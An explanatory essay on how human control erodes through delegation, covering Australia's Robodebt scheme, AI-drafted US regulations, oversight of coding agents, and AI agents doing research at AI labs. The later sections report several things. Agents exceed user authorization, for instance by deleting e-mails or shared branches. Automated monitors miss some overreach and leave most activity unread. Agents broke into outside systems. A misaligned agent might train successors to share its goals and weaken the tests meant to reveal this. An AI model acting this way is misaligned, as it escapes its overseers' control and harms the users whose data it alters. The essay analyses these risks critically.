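Australian income support depends on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients report their earnings to the government as they go, and employers report totals to the tax office. For years the Department of Human Services compared the two sets of figures and reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year. A compliance officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, got payment details from the employer. A mismatch was a reason to investigate but did not by itself prove a debt.

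In 2015 the government approved a plan to pursue 866,857 mismatches from three earlier financial years, which would have taken 43 years at the old pace. The scheme became known as Robodebt. Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints the official inquiry's description of how it worked:

1. The department sent the recipient a letter with the employer's figure and an instruction to confirm or correct it online.
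2. If the recipient did not reply, could not explain the difference or simply agreed with the total, the software divided it evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year.
3. If that average was too high for the benefit the person had received, the software recorded an overpayment. The department could add a 10 percent penalty and send debt collectors.

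Suppose, to simplify the real rules, that a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150. A woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job, earns nothing more and correctly receives the full benefit.

| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
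| Benefit received | A$0 | A$500 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she seems to be entitled to | Not claimed | A$75 |

She appears to have received A$425 too much in each of the last thirteen fortnights, a total of A$5,525. With the penalty, she appears to owe A$6,077.50 of the A$6,500 she received, although her true debt is zero.

Averaging would have given the right answer if her employer had stated the exact dates of her job, but employers only had to give the financial year. She could also have disproved the debt with payslips, but the department's website had advised people to keep them for six months, and the letters asked about earnings from up to five years earlier.

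### Removing the human check

The projected savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. The letters' designers left out the compliance division's telephone number so that recipients would have to respond online. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week, equal to the number of reviews it had previously carried out in a year.

Officials defended averaging as a last resort for people who failed to provide better information. But about 60 percent of people in the 2015 pilots had not responded at all, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, so averaging was always likely to become the normal method. By late January 2017 the online system had produced averaged debts for 99,404 people, 76 percent of those it had been used on.

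The department also had evidence that averaging was inaccurate. In 2014 its own analysis found that just over 95 percent of averaged debts differed from the amount staff had calculated by hand. Some differences may have been small, but any difference meant the department was demanding the wrong sum.

### The legal advice

The idea came from the department's compliance branch, which was under pressure to find savings. Staff there had long used averaging, but sparingly, and usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the person's wages had been steady. Two of the officials who developed the scheme told the inquiry that they saw no conflict with the law because averaging had "always been used". Robodebt resembles other cases of small decisions adding up because a method that was reasonable in a few cases became the basis for hundreds of thousands of debts, and its familiarity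 made the change look minor.

In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, warned that debts calculated this way might not be consistent with it. After further objections in January 2015, a Human Services official removed every mention of averaging and of new legislation from a draft brief to ministers. The final brief again said the law would have to change, but did not make clear that averaging was the reason. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, signed it in February. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March said no legislation was needed and the department would not change how it assessed income.

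The Royal Commission concluded that one senior official had deliberately misled Cabinet and that the head of Human Services had known the proposal was misleading but stayed silent. It also found that Morrison had allowed this by not asking why the proposal no longer seemed to need legislation. Morrison rejected the findings against him.

### How the scheme survived, and how it ended

Public complaints of the kind McCubbins and Schwartz called fire alarms began within months. By January 2017 newspapers were reporting many cases of people whose debts were demonstrably wrong, and some reported a young man's suicide. The commission later heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the department pursued them.

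The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry into the scheme. The Department of Social Services at first withheld its 2014 legal advice, then falsely claimed that the scheme had changed to meet the lawyers' concerns. Its head signed a letter vouching for the scheme's legality without checking it, and the Ombudsman relied heavily on that letter. Ministers then cited the Ombudsman's report as proof that the scheme was lawful, though none of these approvals rested on a sound legal opinion.

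Recipients could also appeal to a tribunal, and several of its members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department recalculated the debts in those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so the rulings were of little use to other recipients.

In 2017, Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, responded to the criticism by requiring a manual step before averaging. This put a person back in the process but kept the faulty method, so staff who applied it carefully would still have reached the wrong answer. Over the next three financial years, the department continued to use averaging in 52 to 66 percent of its debt calculations.

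In August 2018 an outside law firm gave draft advice that the practice was unlawful. Nobody at Social Services had the advice finalised or acted on it. The scheme ended because two recipients took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, the department recalculated the woman's debt as zero, hoping to end the lawsuit without a ruling. But it also asked the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who confirmed in September that averaging alone could not establish a debt.

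The government conceded the second case. In November it announced that it would stop raising debts on averaged income alone, and it closed the scheme in June 2020. It refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled A$1.751 billion in debts. The A$1.751 billion probably includes the refunded debts, because a Senate committee's report, *Accountability and justice*, puts the total raised at about A$1.73 billion, against roughly 433,000 people.

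### How much ministers had granted

Cabinet had knowingly and openly delegated the recovery of overpayments, on a large scale and mostly by computer. It wanted the savings and publicly took credit for them. But it had not knowingly approved averaging, and Parliament had never allowed the department to claim debts on that basis.

The overall result was a different benefit system for people whose income the software averaged. Parliament had based payments on fortnightly income so that people would get help when they had little or no money. The software instead assessed their income over a longer period, and applied this test to payments they had already spent.

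Parliament would probably have refused to change entitlements retrospectively. The commission was certain that a bill to do so would have met opposition in Parliament and among the public. Cabinet's likely response to accurate information is harder to judge. Ministers kept defending the scheme after its faults became public, but they had already approved it by then.

In March 2015, the government could have dropped the proposal and lost only the savings it hoped for. By January 2017, it would also have had to correct nearly 100,000 debts and admit its mistake, and by the end the number of debts to correct had more than quadrupled. The growing number of notices also made the method look sound. The department publicised that about 80 percent of its early letters had led to a debt, and critics called the remaining 20 percent the error rate. But most of the debts came from averaging, so the 80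 percent couldn't show whether people owed the money.

The officials who wrote the rules gained real authority over who owed what, and ministers could announce savings without asking Parliament to change the law. Parliament lost authority without knowing it, and compliance officers lost the power to find out whether a debt existed. One compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, raised her concerns from early 2016 and wrote to the head of the department a year later, with no effect.

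None of this amounted to strategic control, because the scheme failed at its main goal. The government had budgeted for savings of A$4.8 billion, but the scheme saved an estimated A$406 million and cost A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million. Drift played a part, since averaging spread partly through habit, but the scheme got past Cabinet and the Ombudsman because officials hid what they knew.

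Bovens and Zouridis suggested in 2002 that agencies publish their decision trees and that parliaments review how software translates their laws. The *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing the rules and algorithms for independent scrutiny, and attaching to Cabinet proposals any legal advice on the need for legislation. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Terry Carney, a law professor who had ruled against averaging as a tribunal member, argues that the reforms since then protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes of such failures.

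Software can also stop following the law when nobody updates it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the TCF* examines a separate Australian system that automatically cancelled jobseekers' payments. Parliament had amended the law, but the agencies had not updated the system. The Point (2026) reports that the government has since set aside A$44 million to fix such problems, much of it for human decision-makers.

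### Drafting regulations with Gemini

People wrote the fixed rules that Robodebt and the cancellation system followed, but a language model can help write the rules too. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini, and had already used AI for an unpublished aviation rule. At a demonstration for staff, the presenter said Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work. One employee concluded that the staff's job would be to proofread, which is close to what the Dutch officials were doing by the early 1980s.

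People made the larger choices. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, wanted drafts to go from idea to White House review in 30 days, and told staff that "We want good enough". He estimated that Gemini would take no more than 20 minutes to write a draft. But a draft regulation also contains many smaller choices, such as which cargoes count as hazardous and which companies are exempt. A reviewer reading fluent text on a deadline may not notice that Gemini has made these choices.

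Federal law also requires that the reasons agencies publish with their rules reflect real deliberation. According to one employee, the presenter dismissed most of the explanatory text in the department's rules as "word salad" that Gemini could produce. If officials use it that way, the public may be commenting on arguments that nobody in the department has considered. Bridget Dooling, who studies administrative law at Ohio State University, thinks it makes sense to try the tools, but with a lot of scepticism.

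So far the department has openly delegated drafting work, and there is no known result that its leaders would have refused. A bad draft is easy to withdraw before publication, but replacing a final rule usually means repeating the whole procedure. The department has lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers, which leaves fewer people to catch mistakes. Airlines and railways will probably object to an error that costs them money, but one that weakens protection for passengers is more likely to reach the final rule.

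## Coding agents and who makes the planning decisions

Officials who use Gemini would review a finished draft, but someone working with a coding agent can step in during the work. A coding agent is an AI agent that writes and changes software. Suppose the owner of a physiotherapy clinic types "let patients cancel appointments online". The agent searches the clinic's booking program, reads the relevant files, edits some of them, tests the result, fixes anything it broke and reports back. The owner then types the next instruction.

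The owner can ask for a plan and change it before any work starts. During the work, they can answer the agent's questions or interrupt and redirect it. Afterwards, they can read the code or try the program, and ask for changes. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Users who tire of these requests can switch to full auto-approval.

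### Who decides what

The most detailed evidence on who makes the decisions comes from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The researchers had an AI model list the meaningful decisions in each session, attribute each one to the user or to Claude, and classify it as planning or execution. Planning covered what to do, which approach to take and what counted as finished. Execution covered which files to change, what code to write, and which programming language and commands to use.

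On average, users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions and 20 percent of the execution decisions. The number of actions Claude took after each instruction varied with who was deciding and how much the user knew:

| Kind of session | Actions per instruction |
|---|---|
| All sessions | About 10 |
| User makes over 80% of execution decisions | About 8 |
| Claude makes over 80% of planning decisions | About 16 |
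| User appears to be a novice at the task | About 5 |
| User appears to be an expert at the task | About 12 |

Experts start longer runs of work than novices, so a long run doesn't by itself mean the user has lost control. Someone who can say exactly what they want has less need to check in.

The 70 percent figure suggests that people are keeping the large decisions, but it gives every planning decision equal weight, so a user could make seven out of ten and leave Claude the most important one. The line between planning and execution is also debatable. The choice of programming language counts as execution, yet it affects a project's tools and hiring for years.

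Users may also get credit for choices that Claude framed. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude's most common reason for stopping work was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35 percent of stops). A user who picks one makes a planning decision, but Claude may still influence it. The analysts also made their own planning decisions, and they usually chose the method their agent recommended.

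Anthropic sells the agent it studied, and it used a model to interpret the sessions. It reports that its classifiers agreed with a stronger model on most sessions, but says many sessions are too long and complex for human labels to settle which was right. The researchers also excluded non-interactive use, such as scripts that start the agent with nobody at the keyboard. They call this a substantial share of activity, and people probably make fewer of the decisions there.

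Other evidence suggests that the users' share may be shrinking, which a single average can't show. Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, examined the writings of four prominent programmers who adopted coding agents early. In 2025 all four kept decisions about architecture and technology for themselves. In the researchers' 2026 survey of a wider group, people were still accountable for the result, but agents were much more involved throughout the work. However, four enthusiasts are a weak baseline for measuring change.

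### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Anthropic's autonomy study, published in February 2026, compared new users of Claude Code with experienced ones. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20 percent of them. By about 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Interruptions rose too, from about 5 percent of turns among new users to about 9 percent among experienced ones. (A turn is one instruction and the work that follows it.)

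Users may stop checking as they get used to the agent. Or they may skip routine approvals and save their attention for when something goes wrong. Anthropic interprets the figures this second way, and argues that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, not approving every action.

The rise in interruptions is weaker support for this than it looks. Users have little reason to interrupt an agent that asks before each step, so interruptions should rise once the requests stop, even if users pay no more attention. Interruptions also may not replace the refusals that users give up. Users accept 93 percent of permission requests, according to the auto mode report. If each turn had five requests and a user refused 7 percent of requests at random, they would refuse at least one in about 30 percent of turns, more than three times the rate at which experienced users interrupt.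 Only 32 percent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17 percent happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Users also correct agents without interrupting them. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. These users interrupted in only 4.5 percent of turns but pushed back in 45.7 percent, usually by correcting the agent or reporting a failure. This is good evidence that many users stay involved, at least when they can see the fault. Security vulnerabilities can be harder to see, and in the same data, code from sessions in which the agent wrote virtually everything had about 3.8 times as many per line as code people wrote themselves. Such sessions grew from under 20 percent of the total in February 2026 to over half in recent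 months.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers about the code they reviewed and the actions they approved. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Among the others, 67 percent did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who gave agents more freedom also tended to approve actions with less scrutiny, and they didn't make up for it with extra safeguards.

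But only 34 percent of the developers gave agents a lot of autonomy in planning, compared with 53 percent in testing. Their most common reason for intervening, reported by 65 percent, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way. Only 34 percent had intervened because of a risky command. These are the developers' own accounts, but they suggest that each reading of Anthropic's figures is partly right, since people seem to watch an agent's overall direction more closely than its individual actions.

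### Approval fatigue and lost skill

Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" for the habit of clicking "approve" without paying attention. The 93 percent acceptance rate doesn't prove that it happens, because a careful user would accept just as many requests if 93 percent of them were sensible. Evidence of fatigue would have to show users approving actions they would have refused when alert.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the problem gets worse with time. Someone who hands over the work, like an air defence operator who only watches the weapon, gets little practice at it and loses track of what the system is doing, so they get worse at spotting mistakes. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer". They add that companies may train agents on users' approvals. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim,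 the training will reward agents for producing more of it.

If they are right, giving users more time would not be enough. Extra time helps users who approve proposals they are too busy to judge, but it doesn't help users who have lost the ability to judge them. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend that people regularly do some of the work without AI and record their own view before they see the agent's.

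They discuss the objection that users will adapt to agents, as users did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives users a page to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise one step in a plan already under way. The reply is reasonable, but their evidence for lasting damage comes mainly from older forms of automation, studies of other AI tools and people's own reports. They don't follow a group of programmers over several years of supervising agents. It is clearer that a loss of skill would hurt results. In Anthropic's June study, sessions with expert users ended in verified success more than twice as often as sessions with novices.

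Anthropic's remedy for approval fatigue is to delegate the approvals too. In auto mode, a second model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, and blocks dangerous ones that the user hasn't authorised. In a test on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, it wrongly blocked 0.4 percent. It also missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In the cases it missed, it usually identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. Anthropic says auto mode is a big improvement on approving everything automatically, but arguably a step back for someone who checks each action carefully.

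Auto mode also lets the agent edit files inside the project without consulting the second model, because the user can review those changes later. That makes sense for preventing accidents, but those files contain most of the choices about how the software works, so the second model offers little protection against a gradual loss of control over the design.

### Overstepping and drift

An agent oversteps when it does something its user didn't authorise. In one example from Anthropic's log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old working copies of the code. The agent tried to delete the copies on the shared server, although the user may have meant only those on their own machine.

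Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, built a benchmark to measure how often agents exceed their authorization. They expanded 44 documented cases into 286 tasks. Each task has a "contract" with three parts: the user's instruction, what counts as completing it, and specific actions that would exceed it. In one scenario, a user asks which e-mails could be archived or deleted, and the agent deletes some. The researchers deliberately left such actions possible in the test environment, and they included a simulated user who answered questions but never volunteered where the limits were.

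Zhang and colleagues tested four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three software frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 percent of runs, and more reasoning made almost no difference overall. The researchers also compared 87 pairs of tasks. One version of each task had a malicious instruction planted in the material, and the other had only ordinary pressure, such as a message or an event during the task. Agents overstepped in 17.6 percent of the malicious versions and 23.5 percent of the benign ones. The malicious rate may be lower because developers have worked hard to make models resist planted instructions.

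Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0 percent of runs, compared with 21.6 percent for the rest. Asking may have prevented some violations, but agents may ask more often on tasks where they would have behaved well anyway. The overall rate isn't an estimate of how often agents overstep in everyday use, because the researchers built the tasks around situations in which agents had already gone wrong.

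Drift can happen even when every action falls within what the user allowed. The benchmark can't detect this because it tests for particular forbidden actions in tasks with a five-minute limit.

An agent takes over a planning decision more directly when it replaces a plan the user has approved. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, classified 6,623 failures described on Reddit. In 7.5 percent, the agent did work outside the task, and in 11.5 percent it departed from the expected course, for example by abandoning an agreed plan. These are shares of complaints, not of all sessions, and people can complain only about what they notice. When 73 experienced users rated examples of such failures, those they rated most serious were also those they rated hardest to notice.

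### Do execution choices limit later plans?

Suppose the agent built the clinic's booking program to store every appointment in one calendar, because the clinic had one address. Two years later the owner considers opening a second branch and asks what would have to change in the program. The agent replies that nearly every part would, and the owner drops the idea. The owner made the planning decision, but the agent's earlier execution choice had made a second branch harder to add. The owner also depends on the agent for the estimate, much as the Kaiser depended on Moltke.

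Agents do make choices of this kind. In one small test in *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026), researchers gave an agent a list of features but no guidance on architecture (how a program's parts divide the work). The agent delivered every feature, using a simple flat structure nobody asked for. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites an argument by Konrad and colleagues that nobody now reviews many of the architectural decisions agents make.

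Agents also choose dependencies, the ready-made packages that a program relies on. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026), a plan for an experiment, points out that agents add these without explicit instructions and that users may not find out until a security audit. In *YUL* (2026), agents picked an outdated version in 29 percent of runs with one model and 39 percent with another. Updating a version is usually easy, but replacing a package that the whole program relies on may not be.

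*Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of path dependence. The researchers asked four agents to add a feature to a small program, where either of two approaches would work, such as storing a task's number as a number or as text. With no earlier code to imitate, all four agents preferred the same option. When the existing code used the other option, they followed that code in 359 of 360 trials.

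The researchers had told the agents to follow the program's conventions, so the result partly shows that agents do as they are told. In 60 further trials in which all the existing code set the opposite precedent, agents never switched without guidance, but a written rule that took priority over the old code worked 59 times. The precedent was strong but easy to override, as long as somebody knew there was a choice. Such a rule governs only new code, however, so it wouldn't split the clinic's calendar in two.

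*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that extended their own programs in several stages without knowing what would come next. On average, the last stage cost 2.2 times as much as the first. At that rate, a feature that cost $100 to add at the start would cost $220 at the end, so it would no longer be worth adding if its value were $200. Some of the increase probably reflects larger programs and harder requests, though, and newer models may do better than those tested.

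There is also evidence against a general decline. Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, compared 74 open-source projects that had adopted coding agents with 77 similar ones that showed no sign of using them. Over about six months, the adopters' code grew 12.8 percent more than expected, but the number of architectural flaws, such as parts that depend on each other in a circle, barely changed. Six months is short, though, and a design without such flaws can still limit what can be done later, as with the clinic's single calendar, which was a sound design for a single clinic.

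No study has yet measured whether the choices agents make while carrying out a task change what people later plan. Existing studies record code, costs and what agents do next, but not which features people gave up or never asked for. Any such effect could be shrinking, because old choices are easier to undo when an agent can rewrite a whole program with little effort.

### What users have handed over

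Users have knowingly delegated most execution decisions and some of the planning. The clearest cumulative effect is that agents now write much more of the code, which most of these users wanted. By Kahn's test, users would refuse many of the agents' oversteps, such as deleting e-mails. Nobody knows yet whether they would refuse the accumulated design choices, because many users never learn that the agent made them.

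A single edit is easy to reverse because programmers keep earlier versions of their files, but an architecture gets harder to undo as the program grows and more records and customers depend on it. On the first day, the clinic's owner could have asked for a design that allowed several branches, and it would have added almost no work.

Agents have gained authority over how software gets built, but these studies don't show any agent steering a project towards a goal of its own. Vendors may gain some influence through their agents' habits. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, models from both Anthropic and OpenAI had the same preferences on all six choices, which might make a lot of software more alike but gives neither company an advantage. A vendor would gain more if its agent favoured packages or services the vendor sells, but none of these studies tested for that.

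## AI agents in AI companies' own research

The companies that sell coding agents also use them to develop new AI models, including the agents' own successors. Pistillo and colleagues report that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. By November, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent labour for every workday of human labour. It is harder to tell here than anywhere else whether small handovers are adding up to a large one, because the division of work changes within months and the companies hold most of the evidence.

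Pistillo and colleagues call the process "handoff" and divide it into execution, review and decision-making. Execution covers tasks such as writing research code and filtering training data. Review means checking the agents' work for harmful behaviour and for quality. Decision-making includes choosing which questions to investigate and approving steps that are costly or hard to reverse, such as a large training run or a model release.

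According to the paper's evidence, companies have handed over most of the execution and a growing share of the review, while people still set the overall direction and make the major go or no-go decisions. Yet its summary says that decisions such as safety assessments are "increasingly handed off". That claim is based on the rising share of Anthropic's research led by its AI, Claude, but this share mostly measures something other than who makes such decisions.

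### What it means for AI to lead

Anthropic measures the share on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which has six automation levels (AL).

| Level | Who does the work |
|---|---|
| AL0 | People, with no AI involved |
| AL1–AL2 | People, with AI assisting |
| AL3, "AI collaborates" | AI does large chunks under close human direction, and people make the decisions and fit the pieces together |
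| AL4, "AI leads" | AI does most of the task from a general request, and people supervise, correct its course and approve the result |
| AL5 | AI alone |

Suppose a training run keeps crashing. At AL3, an engineer decides which settings to suspect, has an agent test them and works out the cause from the results. At AL4, the engineer asks the agent to find and fix the fault, then approves the fix. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a real case much like the AL4 example. After a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computers with very little explanation. In about two hours, Claude traced the crashes to one obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix.

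Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the work measured was at AL5. Since the work Claude led was at AL4, at least 64 percent was at AL3, where people still direct the work closely.

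IT之家's Chinese report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 broad and narrow categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level.

Claude was therefore grading its own contribution. The scale may also exaggerate the change since February, because a slight improvement in agents' performance on many tasks just below AL4 would move all of them up at once. The percentage alone doesn't show whether the 26 percent includes the choices that matter most.

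Claude also wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, and more than 90 percent by November. The share was in the low single digits before the company launched Claude Code in February 2025. Anthropic says its engineers still supply the goal but no longer need to specify how to reach it.

### Fifty transcripts a week

Anthropic relies mainly on AI to monitor these agents. One system checks actions before they happen. According to IT之家, this system examined more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000. Other monitors review transcripts of finished sessions and flag about 100,000 each week. After more automated filtering, people read about 50 of those.

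Anthropic doesn't publish the total number of transcripts, but it says its monitors flag one or two in every thousand, which implies 50 to 100 million a week. From that, Pistillo and colleagues calculate that people review about 0.0001 percent of agent activity or less. For OpenAI's coding agents, they estimate that 0.001 to 0.01 percent reaches a human reviewer.

These percentages understate how much of the agents' work people see, because they count only dedicated safety review. Engineers who give agents tasks also see many of the results. Reviewing a much larger sample would not necessarily help if the monitors reliably rank the worst cases first.

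If each transcript takes half an hour to read, 50 take 25 hours. Reading 500 in a week would take about six full-time staff, and reading all 100,000 flagged transcripts in a week would take 1,250. Anthropic could afford to have people read considerably more transcripts, but nowhere near all of them.

The reviewers' picture of the agents therefore depends on what other AI systems select for review. Pistillo and colleagues warn that a monitor may share the blind spots of the agents it watches. Coverage is also incomplete. Anthropic's figures cover only its most-used internal platform, and OpenAI has disclosed that some of its agents launched deployments with monitoring disabled.

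### Choosing the next experiment

Agents have gone furthest towards setting research directions in a project that Anthropic published in April 2026. The project studied whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's performance on its own and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, for roughly $18,000.

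The agents proposed and designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, which made it easy to tell good ideas from bad ones. The result also did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

Most research has no such score, so Anthropic also tested judgment on 129 moments when one of its researchers had chosen the wrong next step. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's choice or the researcher's was better. It preferred the choice of the best model of November 2025 51 percent of the time, and that of the best model of April 2026 64 percent of the time. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' choices only about 20 percent of the time.

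The first result shows that Claude's judgment is improving, but not that it is generally better than a researcher's, because Anthropic had picked moments when people went wrong. Anthropic says large gaps remain in how well Claude chooses goals.

An agent can still influence the direction of research by framing the options people choose from. Anthropic's staff now have far more ideas, tools and initiatives than they can pursue, so something has to determine which ones reach the people in charge. If an agent proposes ten experiments and a researcher picks three, the results of those three shape the next ten proposals. The analysts in Anthropic's trial relied on their agent's suggestions for an hour, but researchers can rely on an agent's suggestions for years over the course of a research programme.

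Pistillo and colleagues fear that a misaligned agent, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could exploit that reliance to train the next model to share its goals and to weaken the tests that would reveal this. The new model, being more capable, could then do the same to its successor. A misaligned agent is a realistic possibility, since they cite several incidents in 2026 in which AI companies' agents broke into outside systems. The rest is a prediction, and they describe no case in which an agent passed its goals on.

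### Why the human step shrinks

Even a company that worries about this has a growing reason to delegate more. Suppose one cycle of research takes ten days, nine for designing, coding and running an experiment and one for a person to review the result. Dropping the review would shorten the cycle only from ten days to nine. But if agents cut the other nine days to one, dropping the review would shorten the cycle from two days to one, doubling the pace of research.

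| Time for the other steps | Whole cycle | Review's share of the cycle | Speed-up from dropping review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 days | 10 days | 10% | 1.1 times |
| 1 day | 2 days | 50% | 2 times |
| 0.1 day | 1.1 days | 91% | 11 times |

The reviewer does the same job as before, but the review now takes up half the cycle. A company that keeps the review completes about 180 cycles a year, while a rival that drops it completes 365. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, the part of a process that doesn't speed up limits how fast the whole can go. As long as the one-day review stays, speeding up the other steps can make this cycle at most ten times faster than it was at the start.

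As Anthropic's agents wrote more code, human code review became a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it can be merged. In a retrospective test, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That makes it a useful addition to human review, since people had missed those bugs, but it would have missed the other two thirds.

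Pistillo and colleagues quote another Anthropic finding, that Claude sessions spend about 80 percent of their time waiting for human input. A session that never had to wait would finish in a fifth of the time. The company would gain less overall, because an engineer with five sessions open can attend to only one at a time, so the other four wait even though the engineer is fully occupied. Idle agents also cost little compared with idle people. But the figure shows that managers will look for savings in human time, because little other time is left to save.

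A company can relieve the pressure without giving up the review by running several projects side by side, so that work continues on one while a person reads the results of another. It can also save human review for the results that would be hardest to undo. Neither helps much with decisions that everything else depends on, such as whether to start the next big training run, and people still make those decisions.

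### How much faster research has become

The most thorough outside evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the study, reviewed internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and guess that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. On those figures, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old rate.

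The estimate is rough. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so outsiders can't check how METR weighed it.

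Faster research also doesn't mean that agents are running it. According to a summary by Globaia, METR found that the speed-up comes mainly from AI helping researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

Anthropic's figures suggest that people still limit the pace. By the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much. METR estimates that the models themselves are advancing at only twice their earlier pace. These figures measure different things, and Anthropic thinks the first two overstate productivity, but their order matches what Amdahl's law predicts.

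Thomas Kwa of METR argues that even instant coding can't more than double a researcher's useful output if half their time used to go to other work and that work is a strict bottleneck. This is his personal analysis, and some of his colleagues dispute it.

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Decrypt's report on this, "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet", adds that the company saw no significant speed-up in its progress. By late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive there, was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International.

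The 88 percent doesn't prove that DeepMind has delegated less than Anthropic, because the same work could count as human-steered at DeepMind and AI-led at Anthropic. An engineer who gives an agent a general request, corrects its course and approves the result has steered the work, but by Anthropic's definition the AI led it.

Anthropic has its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company meets it when capabilities improve twice as fast as their best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automated research is a plausible cause. In a filing for its stock market listing in November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, thinks it already has. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's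 Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the company had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold by then. Like "activated against" in Vietnam, the written limit leaves room for judgment, and Anthropic, which benefits from the work, is the first to judge whether it has been reached.

How soon AI could build its successors unaided is also disputed. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that a naive extrapolation suggests this is less than a year away, and that METR saw no bottleneck in the way. He adds that the estimates could be wrong and that bottlenecks could still appear. Human review could be one, but only while companies keep it.

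### A wait between models

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that the industry should "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). In November, he proposed legislation in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

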